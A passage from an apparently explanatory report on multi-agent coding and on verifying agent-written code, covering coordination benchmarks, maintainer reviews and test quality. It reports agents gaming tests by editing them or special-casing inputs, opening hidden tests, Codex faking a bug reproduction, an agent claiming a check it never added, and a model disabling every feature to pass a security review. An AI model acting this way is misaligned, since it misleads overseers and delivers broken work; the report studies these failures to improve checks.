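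Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that had to build both features. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Each extra agent presumably added another feature to build, which would explain part of the decline.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise success. They mostly used messages to agree on who would edit which lines, and they were fairly good at it. When the first message contained a plan, 29% of runs had a merge conflict, compared with 51% otherwise. But the agents often failed to agree on what the code should do. For example, one pair divided the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values their two features should use.

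Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and found three causes:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent had clearly described what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work did not exist.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done, but the merged code contained no such check.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents did not exchange the information they needed. In one run, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer.

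With 50 runs, the percentages are rough, and the models date from 2025. The set-up also differs from delegation because the agents are equals and neither knows the whole task. A main agent would know about both features, so it could settle the shared parts in advance or give both features to the same subagent. CooperBench shows what happens when no agent does either.

### The rounding rule that no agent owned

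In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded 1,902 runs in which one to sixteen agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on small Python tasks. One task was to calculate invoices in eight steps. Each agent received a full description of its own steps and had to work out with the others how the steps connected. Teams of two and teams of four each succeeded in nine out of ten runs. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed in all ten.

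Every failure occurred between step 7, which computes the tax, and step 8, which formats the invoices. The description of step 7 required the tax to stay unrounded, and that of step 8 required rounding every figure once, at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent had both descriptions and could see how they fit together, but in the teams of eight, two agents had one description each.

Suppose an invoice has a pre-tax amount of 10.004 and a tax of 1.004. The total is 11.008, which rounds to 11.01. If the tax step rounds its result to 1.00 first, the total becomes 11.004, which rounds to 11.00, a cent too low. The tax of 1.00 still looks correct by itself, the formatting step works as intended, and the program runs without raising an error.

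More communication did not help. The agents discussed rounding in all ten failed runs and exchanged more messages than the teams of four did. In the study's other tasks, telling one agent it was the coordinator did not reliably affect success either.

The eight-step calculation failed because its rounding rule spanned steps 7 and 8, which went to different agents, and neither agent was responsible for it. The number of agents was not in itself the cause, since sixteen agents with one step each succeeded in all 20 runs of a different, sixteen-step calculation. A main agent could have avoided the failure by giving both steps to one subagent or by putting the whole rule in both prompts. A test comparing a complete invoice with the right answer would at least have caught the error.

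These tasks are artificial and were run with only one model, and ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. The agents also opened the hidden tests in 234 of the study's runs, which may have inflated some success rates. Still, the difference between nine successes in ten runs and none in ten is too large to be chance.

The number of boundaries between parts can grow faster than the number of parts. Eight parts in a chain have 7 boundaries, but if every part has to fit every other, there are 28. If every part is correct and each boundary has an independent 3% chance of a mismatch, the whole works 81% of the time with 7 boundaries and 43% with 28. Better gates on the individual parts would not change these figures, so a bound on the failure rate of each subagent's work does not give a bound for the merged result.

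### Delegating, taking turns or working at the same time

Newer models still have this problem, but how the work is organised makes a large difference. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 155 tasks, each with two requests for the same codebase. Some pairs of requests are complementary, meaning the two pieces of code must share an interface, such as the format of the data one passes to the other. Other pairs are "contradictory", meaning both requests change the same code and simply merging two separate solutions fails, although one program could satisfy both. For example, one developer might want a sort that ignores capitalisation while another wants an option for descending order, and their agents both replace the same line.

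The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. Cost is token use weighted by price, relative to a single agent.

| How the work is organised | Contradictory: success | Complementary: success | Cost (contradictory, complementary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1, 1 |
| A main agent that gives each request to a subagent | 58% | 77% | 1.58, 1.18 |
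| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18, 1.12 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17, 1.14 |
| Two agents at once, able to send messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42, 1.43 |
| The same, and each knows the other's request | 56% | 83% | 2.74, 1.31 |

The second row is the most direct evidence on subagents. With delegation, Opus succeeded on two fewer of the 50 contradictory tasks and three fewer of the 35 complementary ones, which could easily be chance. The result is clearer for the three open-weight models that Mediratta and colleagues ran in both Claude Code and Codex. Delegation did worse than a single agent in all six combinations of model and tool, with average success of 46% against 60% on contradictory tasks and 59% against 72% on complementary ones. But it was cheaper on average for these models, so delegation does not always cost more.

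Delegation did far better than two agents working in parallel without knowing about each other. A main agent has read both requests, so it can warn each subagent about the other's work. The last row supports this explanation, since parallel agents recovered most of the loss once each knew the other's task.

Mediratta and colleagues also tested whether good checks on each half are enough. On contradictory tasks, they gave each parallel agent the real tests for its own request, and joint success rose only to 38%. A single agent with the tests for both requests reached 98%. In 58% of the failed parallel runs on these tasks, both halves passed their own tests, but no way of merging them passed the combined tests.

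Nearly all of those failures caused a merge conflict, so a team would at least notice them. Failures on complementary tasks are harder to notice. In 53% of them, the two halves merged without conflict but used different names, function call forms or data shapes, so a gate that checks only for merge conflicts would accept the code.

The messages were better than those in CooperBench. Most conversations were about the right piece of code, and many reached a concrete agreement. But agents left about a third of the messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Ownership mattered here too. When the agents knew each other's requests, runs in which they assigned an owner to the contested code succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% of the time when they didn't.

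The tasks were chosen because they require coordination, so the success rates don't measure how often ordinary work fails. Splitting a job into parts that hardly interact may lower the success rate very little.

### Which conflicts planning can prevent

A main agent can try to prevent clashes in advance or deal with them as they appear. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) compares these approaches in a small benchmark, NP-Bench. The planner it tests needs a list of the files each piece of work will change and a list of the interfaces it relies on. Pieces can run at the same time only if they change different files. If one piece changes an interface, the planner merges it before the pieces that use that interface, and tells the agents working on those pieces what the new interface will be.

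In nine scripted scenarios, the merged code worked in one without coordination, in four when agents received warnings about each other's edits, and in all nine with the planner. Warnings were enough when agents worked in sequence, because the second agent received them before starting. When agents edited the same file at the same time, the warnings came too late to help.

Muku then tested live agents on an interface change. One agent changed an invoice field from dollars to cents while another wrote code that added up the invoices. Their changes merged without a conflict, but the total was wrong unless the second agent adapted to the new unit. With Claude Opus 4.8, the merged code worked in none of 15 runs without coordination, none of 15 with a warning and all 15 with the planner. With the planner, GPT-5-Codex succeeded in all five runs and the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five.

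The comparison is biased towards the planner because its instructions described the new field exactly, while the warning mentioned only that a teammate might be editing something. A detailed warning might have worked just as well. Muku was also testing their own tool and wrote the lists of files and interfaces by hand. Even 15 successes in 15 runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%.

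This kind of planning can prevent only the conflicts that someone can list before the work begins. In the invoice calculation, each of the eight agents had its own file, so the planner would have helped only if someone had recognised the rounding rule as part of an interface and written it down.

Agents can also record interfaces as they work, and the harness can then check code against them. In *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each agent declares the functions its module will offer, how to call them and what they return. The harness creates placeholder modules from these declarations so other agents can start at once. It rejects finished code that does not match its declaration. If a declaration changes, agents that depend on it can't finish until they have read the new version.

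Xue and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks in which agents build a whole repository from a written description. Teams of three workers had an average test pass rate 10.6% higher than a single agent's and 28.2% higher than that of a team that exchanged ordinary messages. On one benchmark, the team with ordinary messages spent about 27% of its tokens repeating earlier exploration and another 22% redoing work because of incompatible decisions.

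This is good evidence that a team of agents can beat a single agent at programming when a gate checks the interfaces. The gate analyzes the code without running it, so it would catch a missing function or a wrong argument, but not a tax calculation that rounds one step too early.

### When several agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. The teams differed in whether they had a coordinator and whether their members could talk to each other. All had the same tools and total computing budget as the single agent. The table shows the change in success relative to a single agent for the worst and best kinds of team on five of the benchmarks.

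| Kind of task | Success of a single agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | Above 45% for most models | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a game based on Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Financial questions divide well among agents, because one can search company filings while others search the news. In the game, however, each action depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team split these three steps among three agents and used much of its budget on messages. Because the budget was fixed, each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone, so a company willing to pay more might get better results from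 a team.

Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents tend not to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), reports that this rule correctly predicted the effect of teams in 94% of the configurations on SWE-bench Verified and a set of terminal tasks. The size of the losses on software issues is uncertain because each configuration attempted only 20 issues.

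The rule fits Oota and colleagues' result on the same benchmark, where separate workers helped three models that each resolved fewer than 40% of the issues alone. The rule also suggests that stronger models will gain less from delegation on any given task, although people may then give them larger tasks.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that errors grow 17.2-fold in teams where nobody checks the members' work, and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator that does. These figures are estimates, based on the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, and a central check helped on both measures.

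How agents are organised can matter as much as how many there are. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents building web applications under ten arrangements. On a messaging app, DeepSeek V4 Pro's best score was 90 out of 100 when an architect, programmers and a tester worked almost one after another, and 43 when the agents reviewed each other's proposals as open-source contributors do. GPT-5.5 scored between 86 and 96 under every arrangement, while Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 72 to 97. Across the study, orderly pipelines did best, and close supervision by a manager agent made results worse.

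In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), total token use also kept rising as the team grew, although use per agent was lowest with about eight agents.

### Very large programs

Agents have nevertheless produced some very large programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes porting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude ported about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the directing, with support from a team. That engineer said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

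Other projects wrote new programs instead of translating old ones. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic presented a C compiler built by a team of Claude agents working in parallel. Willison compares it to a web browser that the company Cursor had its agents write from scratch. Cursor used planners to create tasks, workers to carry them out and a judge to decide at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. Hundreds of agents ran for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code.

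When Cursor announced the browser, the project was failing its own automatic checks and had no build instructions. Cursor fixed both problems within days, and Willison got the browser to run. Pages were readable and looked mostly right, but had obvious faults such as a garbled tab title and buttons without their proper style. Willison was impressed but did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome soon. The failing checks and visible faults show that a judge agent's decision that the work is finished is not enough.

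In all four projects, the team started with an outside reference for what the program should do. A port has the old program, so anyone can run the same input through both versions and compare the results. A subagent that needs to know which module rounds the tax or converts the time can also look it up in the old code instead of negotiating with the others. A C compiler has a language standard and other compilers to compare with. Browsers have published standards, which Cursor's agents had in their repository, and Willison calls the existing test suites for browsers "the cheat code" for building one. In CooperBench, by contrast, the features were new, and nothing in the repository showed how they should fit together.

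The two rewrites also had an engineer in charge throughout, so they show how much one person can get done with agents, but not how far the agents could have gone alone. People seldom write about rewrites they abandoned, so these two successes give no failure rate. They also don't show that several agents did better than one would have, given enough time.

A smaller case closely resembles the library upgrade. In November 2025 Willison was updating Datasette plugins to work with Datasette's newest release, and had finished 35. He gave the work to Codex, running up to six agents at once. Each agent worked alone in one plugin's repository, read the same upgrade guide, and applied fixes until the tests passed. The agents didn't have to coordinate, because the new release had already settled the interface that all the plugins use, and there was nothing to merge. They shared only the guide, so a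 mistake in it could have affected every plugin.

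## When code passes its tests and is still wrong

The agents that upgraded the Datasette plugins worked until the tests passed, and most coding agents stop at the same point. Tests verify only part of what makes a change acceptable, though people often call programming a verifiable task because a program can check the result. Tests cover only some inputs, and most test suites don't check whether the code is secure, readable, well documented or consistent with the rest of the program.

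*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working code change that a maintainer, someone who looks after an open-source project and decides what goes into it, would refuse. The task was to send every warning in a C++ program through one new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function, so no test of the output can detect the difference. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will reach the file.

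Ordinary code can check some requirements beyond correct output. A formatter can check the layout, and a short script can check that a change touches only certain files. But a person or an LLM has to judge whether a design suits the rest of the program.

### METR's comparisons with human review

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared test results with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without access to the tests that came with the human solutions, and its code passed those tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions, each from a different task, and judged that none could go into the project without substantial further work.

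| Problem | In the 11 submissions that failed the tests | In the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of the agent's own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Faults in formatting, style checks or types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as brittle or wordy code | 64% | 50% |

With only four passing submissions, the true share of mergeable ones could still be as high as 53%. The unmergeable work was still useful, since METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. Both projects have high standards, and the harness was basic.

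The test results were in line with METR's time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and these tasks took people 1.3 hours on average. This suggests the horizon predicted fairly well how often the agent would get the core function right, but not how often its work would be ready to use.

In the follow-up, METR (2026), four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, and nearly all had passed its tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%.

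METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models' average score from maintainers was still 24 percentage points below their average score from the tests, and about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

Dividing by 0.68 treats the maintainers as a verifier with τ = 68% and f = 0. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the patches were good, not 50%. However, the agents had only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a first review. METR expects that better prompting and feedback would fix many of the problems.

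The maintainers rejected patches because they didn't solve the issue, broke other code or were badly written. If all three count as failures, the residual failure rate is one half, though a team that cares only about behaviour would count fewer. At a rate of one half, a $20 review that catches 80% of bad patches pays for itself if merging a bad patch would cost more than $50.

### Newer results

The newest comparable results come from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers write its tasks and the criteria for merging. As Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains, each patch has to pass hidden tests and meet the maintainer's own requirements. If it fails any requirement that would block a merge, it scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets.

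In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on a new set of larger tasks with stricter criteria. They had scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. No patch can score more than 100%, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's patches must have met every blocking requirement.

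Agents clearly produce far more mergeable code than they did in early 2025, but it is less clear how much the gap between passing tests and being mergeable has closed. The newest model in METR's comparison came out in 2025, and FrontierCode's score combines tests with the other requirements, so we can't tell from it how many rejected patches worked. Task sizes also differ greatly, with human patches averaging over 500 changed lines in METR's first study and about 17 in its second.

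### Tests that cover too little

Incomplete testing is one reason code can pass its tests and still be wrong. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug. Cognition expects a thorough agent to find and fix both. But if the tests cover only the reported part, a patch that fixes only that part will pass.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* checked SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public tasks, for tests that an incomplete solution could pass. Experienced engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had such tests. Agents based on Codex, reviewing the same material, found them in 4.1%.

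Faulty tests can also reject good work. Many of this benchmark's tests require details that the task never mentions. Counting every kind of fault, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If OpenAI's estimate is right, these models now pass many broken tasks too, so a pass is weak evidence that the work is right.

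### Requirements that are wrong or missing

Complete tests don't help if nobody has stated the right requirement. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library. A maintainer had fixed three faults in one function with a single change. The benchmark's task describes only one of them, a missing solution to an equation, but its tests check all three. Models often fixed the described fault correctly but failed the tests. If the tests had covered only that fault, the same patches would have passed with the other two faults still in the code.

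The audit covered 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit chose tasks that a model struggled with, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

Some models passed such tests by recalling the answer from training. One task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the web framework Django had added a parameter with that name. An agent working on a company's private code would have no such memory.

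### Agents that satisfy the test instead of the task

An agent can also pass a test without doing what the test is meant to check. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens by altering the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. In one version, a single test expected a wrong value. In another, two tests contradicted each other. The agents were told to follow the description and to stop if the tests were flawed, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions.

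GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from SWE-bench when the tests contained one wrong value, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short, single-function problems whose tests contained one wrong value. Some agents passed by editing the tests, and others by writing code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

Newer models still reward hack, at rates that vary considerably. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. On short problems, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. A second model caught all 55 exploits in that study.

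These rates are not values of f for ordinary work, where an honest solution can usually pass. But some real tests do reject correct solutions, like those that appeared in the audits and the outdated test in the cerberus repository. If 5% of a team's upgrades come with such a test and the agent exploits 54% of those tests, then 2.7% of the team's upgrades will be accepted and wrong for this reason alone.

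Some models exploit faulty tests much less often when they can escalate to a person. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate of exploiting contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. In the example, a rate of 9% would reduce the 2.7% to about 0.5%. The wording of the task also affects the rate. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 exploited the tests 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under a prompt that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only reduced the rate from 66% to 54%.

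### Security fixes that switched everything off

In October 2026 Willison reported a case from Spawn, an online game whose players change the world by typing requests. Agents, mostly using Anthropic's Fable models, write its code and release new versions every hour. The company tried using GPT-6 Astra to apply fixes from a security review, and everything stopped working. The company's Jacob Sansbury said Astra "made the insecure things secure by turning them off". It had disabled every feature and marked each one to be turned on again after the fixes.

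A gate that only repeated the attacks from the security review would have accepted this work, because an attack on a disabled feature fails. No requirement said that players must still be able to use the game, probably because it seemed too obvious to write down. It is hard to tell from Sansbury's short account whether Astra misjudged the task or meant the shutdown to be temporary, which can be reasonable when a system is under attack.

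The case is one anecdote and gives no failure rate, but it suggests pairing each test that checks that an attack fails with one that checks that a legitimate user can still do the same thing. Spawn's staff could easily notice a game in which nothing worked, and they can undo a broken change in 30 seconds. But if an agent disabled only a rarely used export function, the loss might go unnoticed for months.

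### Hidden tests

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from fitting its code to them. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, this reduced exploitation to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored that performance. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing special cases to pass them.

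Solutions, like tests, have to be inaccessible to the agent. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that agents found shortcuts to solutions through the benchmark's environment, and the center changed the setup to close them. METR also had to discard runs in which the agent found the human solution online.

Hidden tests therefore lower f only for wrong work that an agent has fitted to the tests. Hiding a test doesn't make it check anything more. METR's 2025 tests were hidden, and the four submissions that passed them were still not ready to merge. If a hidden test is wrong, it will reject correct work, and the agent can't point out the mistake.

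### Tests by a separate author

As with VeriMAP's checks, an agent's own tests can repeat its misreading of the task. Having a separate agent write the tests before the code exists partly avoids this. Suppose an agent misreads 10 tasks in 100, 4 through its own slips and 6 because the description would mislead any reader. The wrong code would pass the agent's own tests in all 10 cases. A second agent's tests would probably catch most of the 4 slips but none of the other 6, so this method lowers f only for the agent's own slips.

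The evidence for this practice comes mostly from experience. When Willison and Alex Garcia fixed security problems in Datasette, one of them usually produced the tests that exposed a problem and the other produced the fix. They worked with different models, and Willison found the arrangement very productive. But two people also looked at every issue, so the benefit may not carry over to two agents.

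The quality of model-written tests is another obstacle. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu reports that everyone he has asked who cares about testing thinks the tests models write by default are poor. A compiler engineer he quotes describes them as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review".

Lu and colleagues automatically remove the least useful tests by running an agent's new tests on the original, faulty code, where they have to fail. A test that passes both before and after a fix gives no evidence that the fix did anything. In the library upgrade, a new test for the backup script should fail when the old script runs with version 2. This check shows that the tests detect the original fault, but not that they cover enough.

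### Random inputs and comparison with an older version

Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks that a general property holds for all of them, such as that saving a list of records and loading it again returns the same list. This check would expose the function from the earlier example that silently drops duplicates, but only if some of the generated lists contain duplicates, which almost never happens when every record is a long random string.

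Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs, such as the old and new versions in a port, and compares their outputs. Cognition describes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The hidden check runs the new code and the original on many kinds of network and compares the answers. The method also suits the library upgrade. It can't check a feature that has no older version, and it treats any bug in the old program as correct.

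Repeated testing is worthwhile when the inputs are new each time, because a fixed set of inputs that misses a fault once will keep missing it. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, testing 1,000 new random inputs a day leaves about a 0.1% chance of missing it after a week.

Luu worked at Centaur, which designed processors with about 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Around 1,000 machines ran tests day and night, mostly on newly generated inputs. The company did not review code by default, yet it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Processors have unusually exact specifications, but Luu has since found that the method also works on many kinds of software. In his experience, random testing finds more bugs than asking a model to look for them, with fewer false alarms.

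Luu finds that random tests written by models expose real bugs within minutes on most projects but miss basic cases, because the models don't vary the inputs in ways likely to cause trouble. Someone has to direct the models, or the system needs another source of information, such as customers' bug reports. All of this is one engineer's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it agrees with the arithmetic. Random and differential testing probably do the most to lower f for wrong behaviour when a team can state the property or has an older version to compare with.

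### Formal specifications

Once code has been proved to meet its specification, any remaining errors are in the specification. For example, the specification might require that no request without a password reaches the database. A program with every feature switched off meets this requirement, so whoever writes the specification also has to think to state what legitimate users can do.

Formal tools can also find faults in the requirements before an agent starts work. *SpecGuard* (2026) translates a task's description and its tests into the language of the proof checker Lean, then tries to prove that no program could satisfy both. In one evaluation it reported nine conflicts and proved eight of them in Lean. A gate could use such a proof to send the task back to a person, instead of leaving an agent to choose between failing and cheating. A mistake in the translation can still produce a false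 conflict or hide a real one. If the description doesn't mention the behaviour that a test checks, a formal tool can't supply the missing requirement.

### Review by a second model

A second model can check for problems that tests miss, such as unclear code, missing documentation or a change that goes beyond the task. FrontierCode uses an LLM judge for checks like these. In the background example, if the reviewer caught half of the wrong upgrades that passed the tests and rejected 5% of the correct ones, the residual failure rate would fall from 8.7% to about 4.8%.

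Reviewers miss more in larger tasks. The models that Zhong and colleagues used as reviewers detected 86% to 89% of exploits in short problems, but only 42% to 65% in the larger SWE-bench tasks. Engineers at Anthropic found that models told to look for flaws were very effective but had to be steered away from complicating the code to handle hypothetical problems, and Willison has had the same experience. In Luu's projects, having several independent agents check each reported bug substantially reduced false alarms.

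A reviewer should also run the code rather than rely on the agent's evidence. In 2025 Luu asked Codex to find the change that introduced a bug. Codex named a change and produced a convincing video of the feature working before it and failing after it. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

Review lowers f for a wider range of problems than any other remedy, but it offers no guarantee, and a second model may miss the same errors as the first. A reviewer also can't detect a violation of a requirement it wasn't given and can't infer from the code.

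A team can measure how much any of these remedies helps by attacking its own gate. The person who writes each FrontierCode task tries to pass it with a deliberately wrong solution, as a lazy or hostile programmer might, then checks whether it rejects a correct solution that differs from the reference. The first exercise tests f and the second tests τ. If a team writes 30 wrong upgrades and its gate rejects them all, f for mistakes of that kind is below 9.5%, with ε at 5%. The agent's own mistakes may be harder to catch, so the best wrong upgrades to use are ones the agent produced and a person later found.
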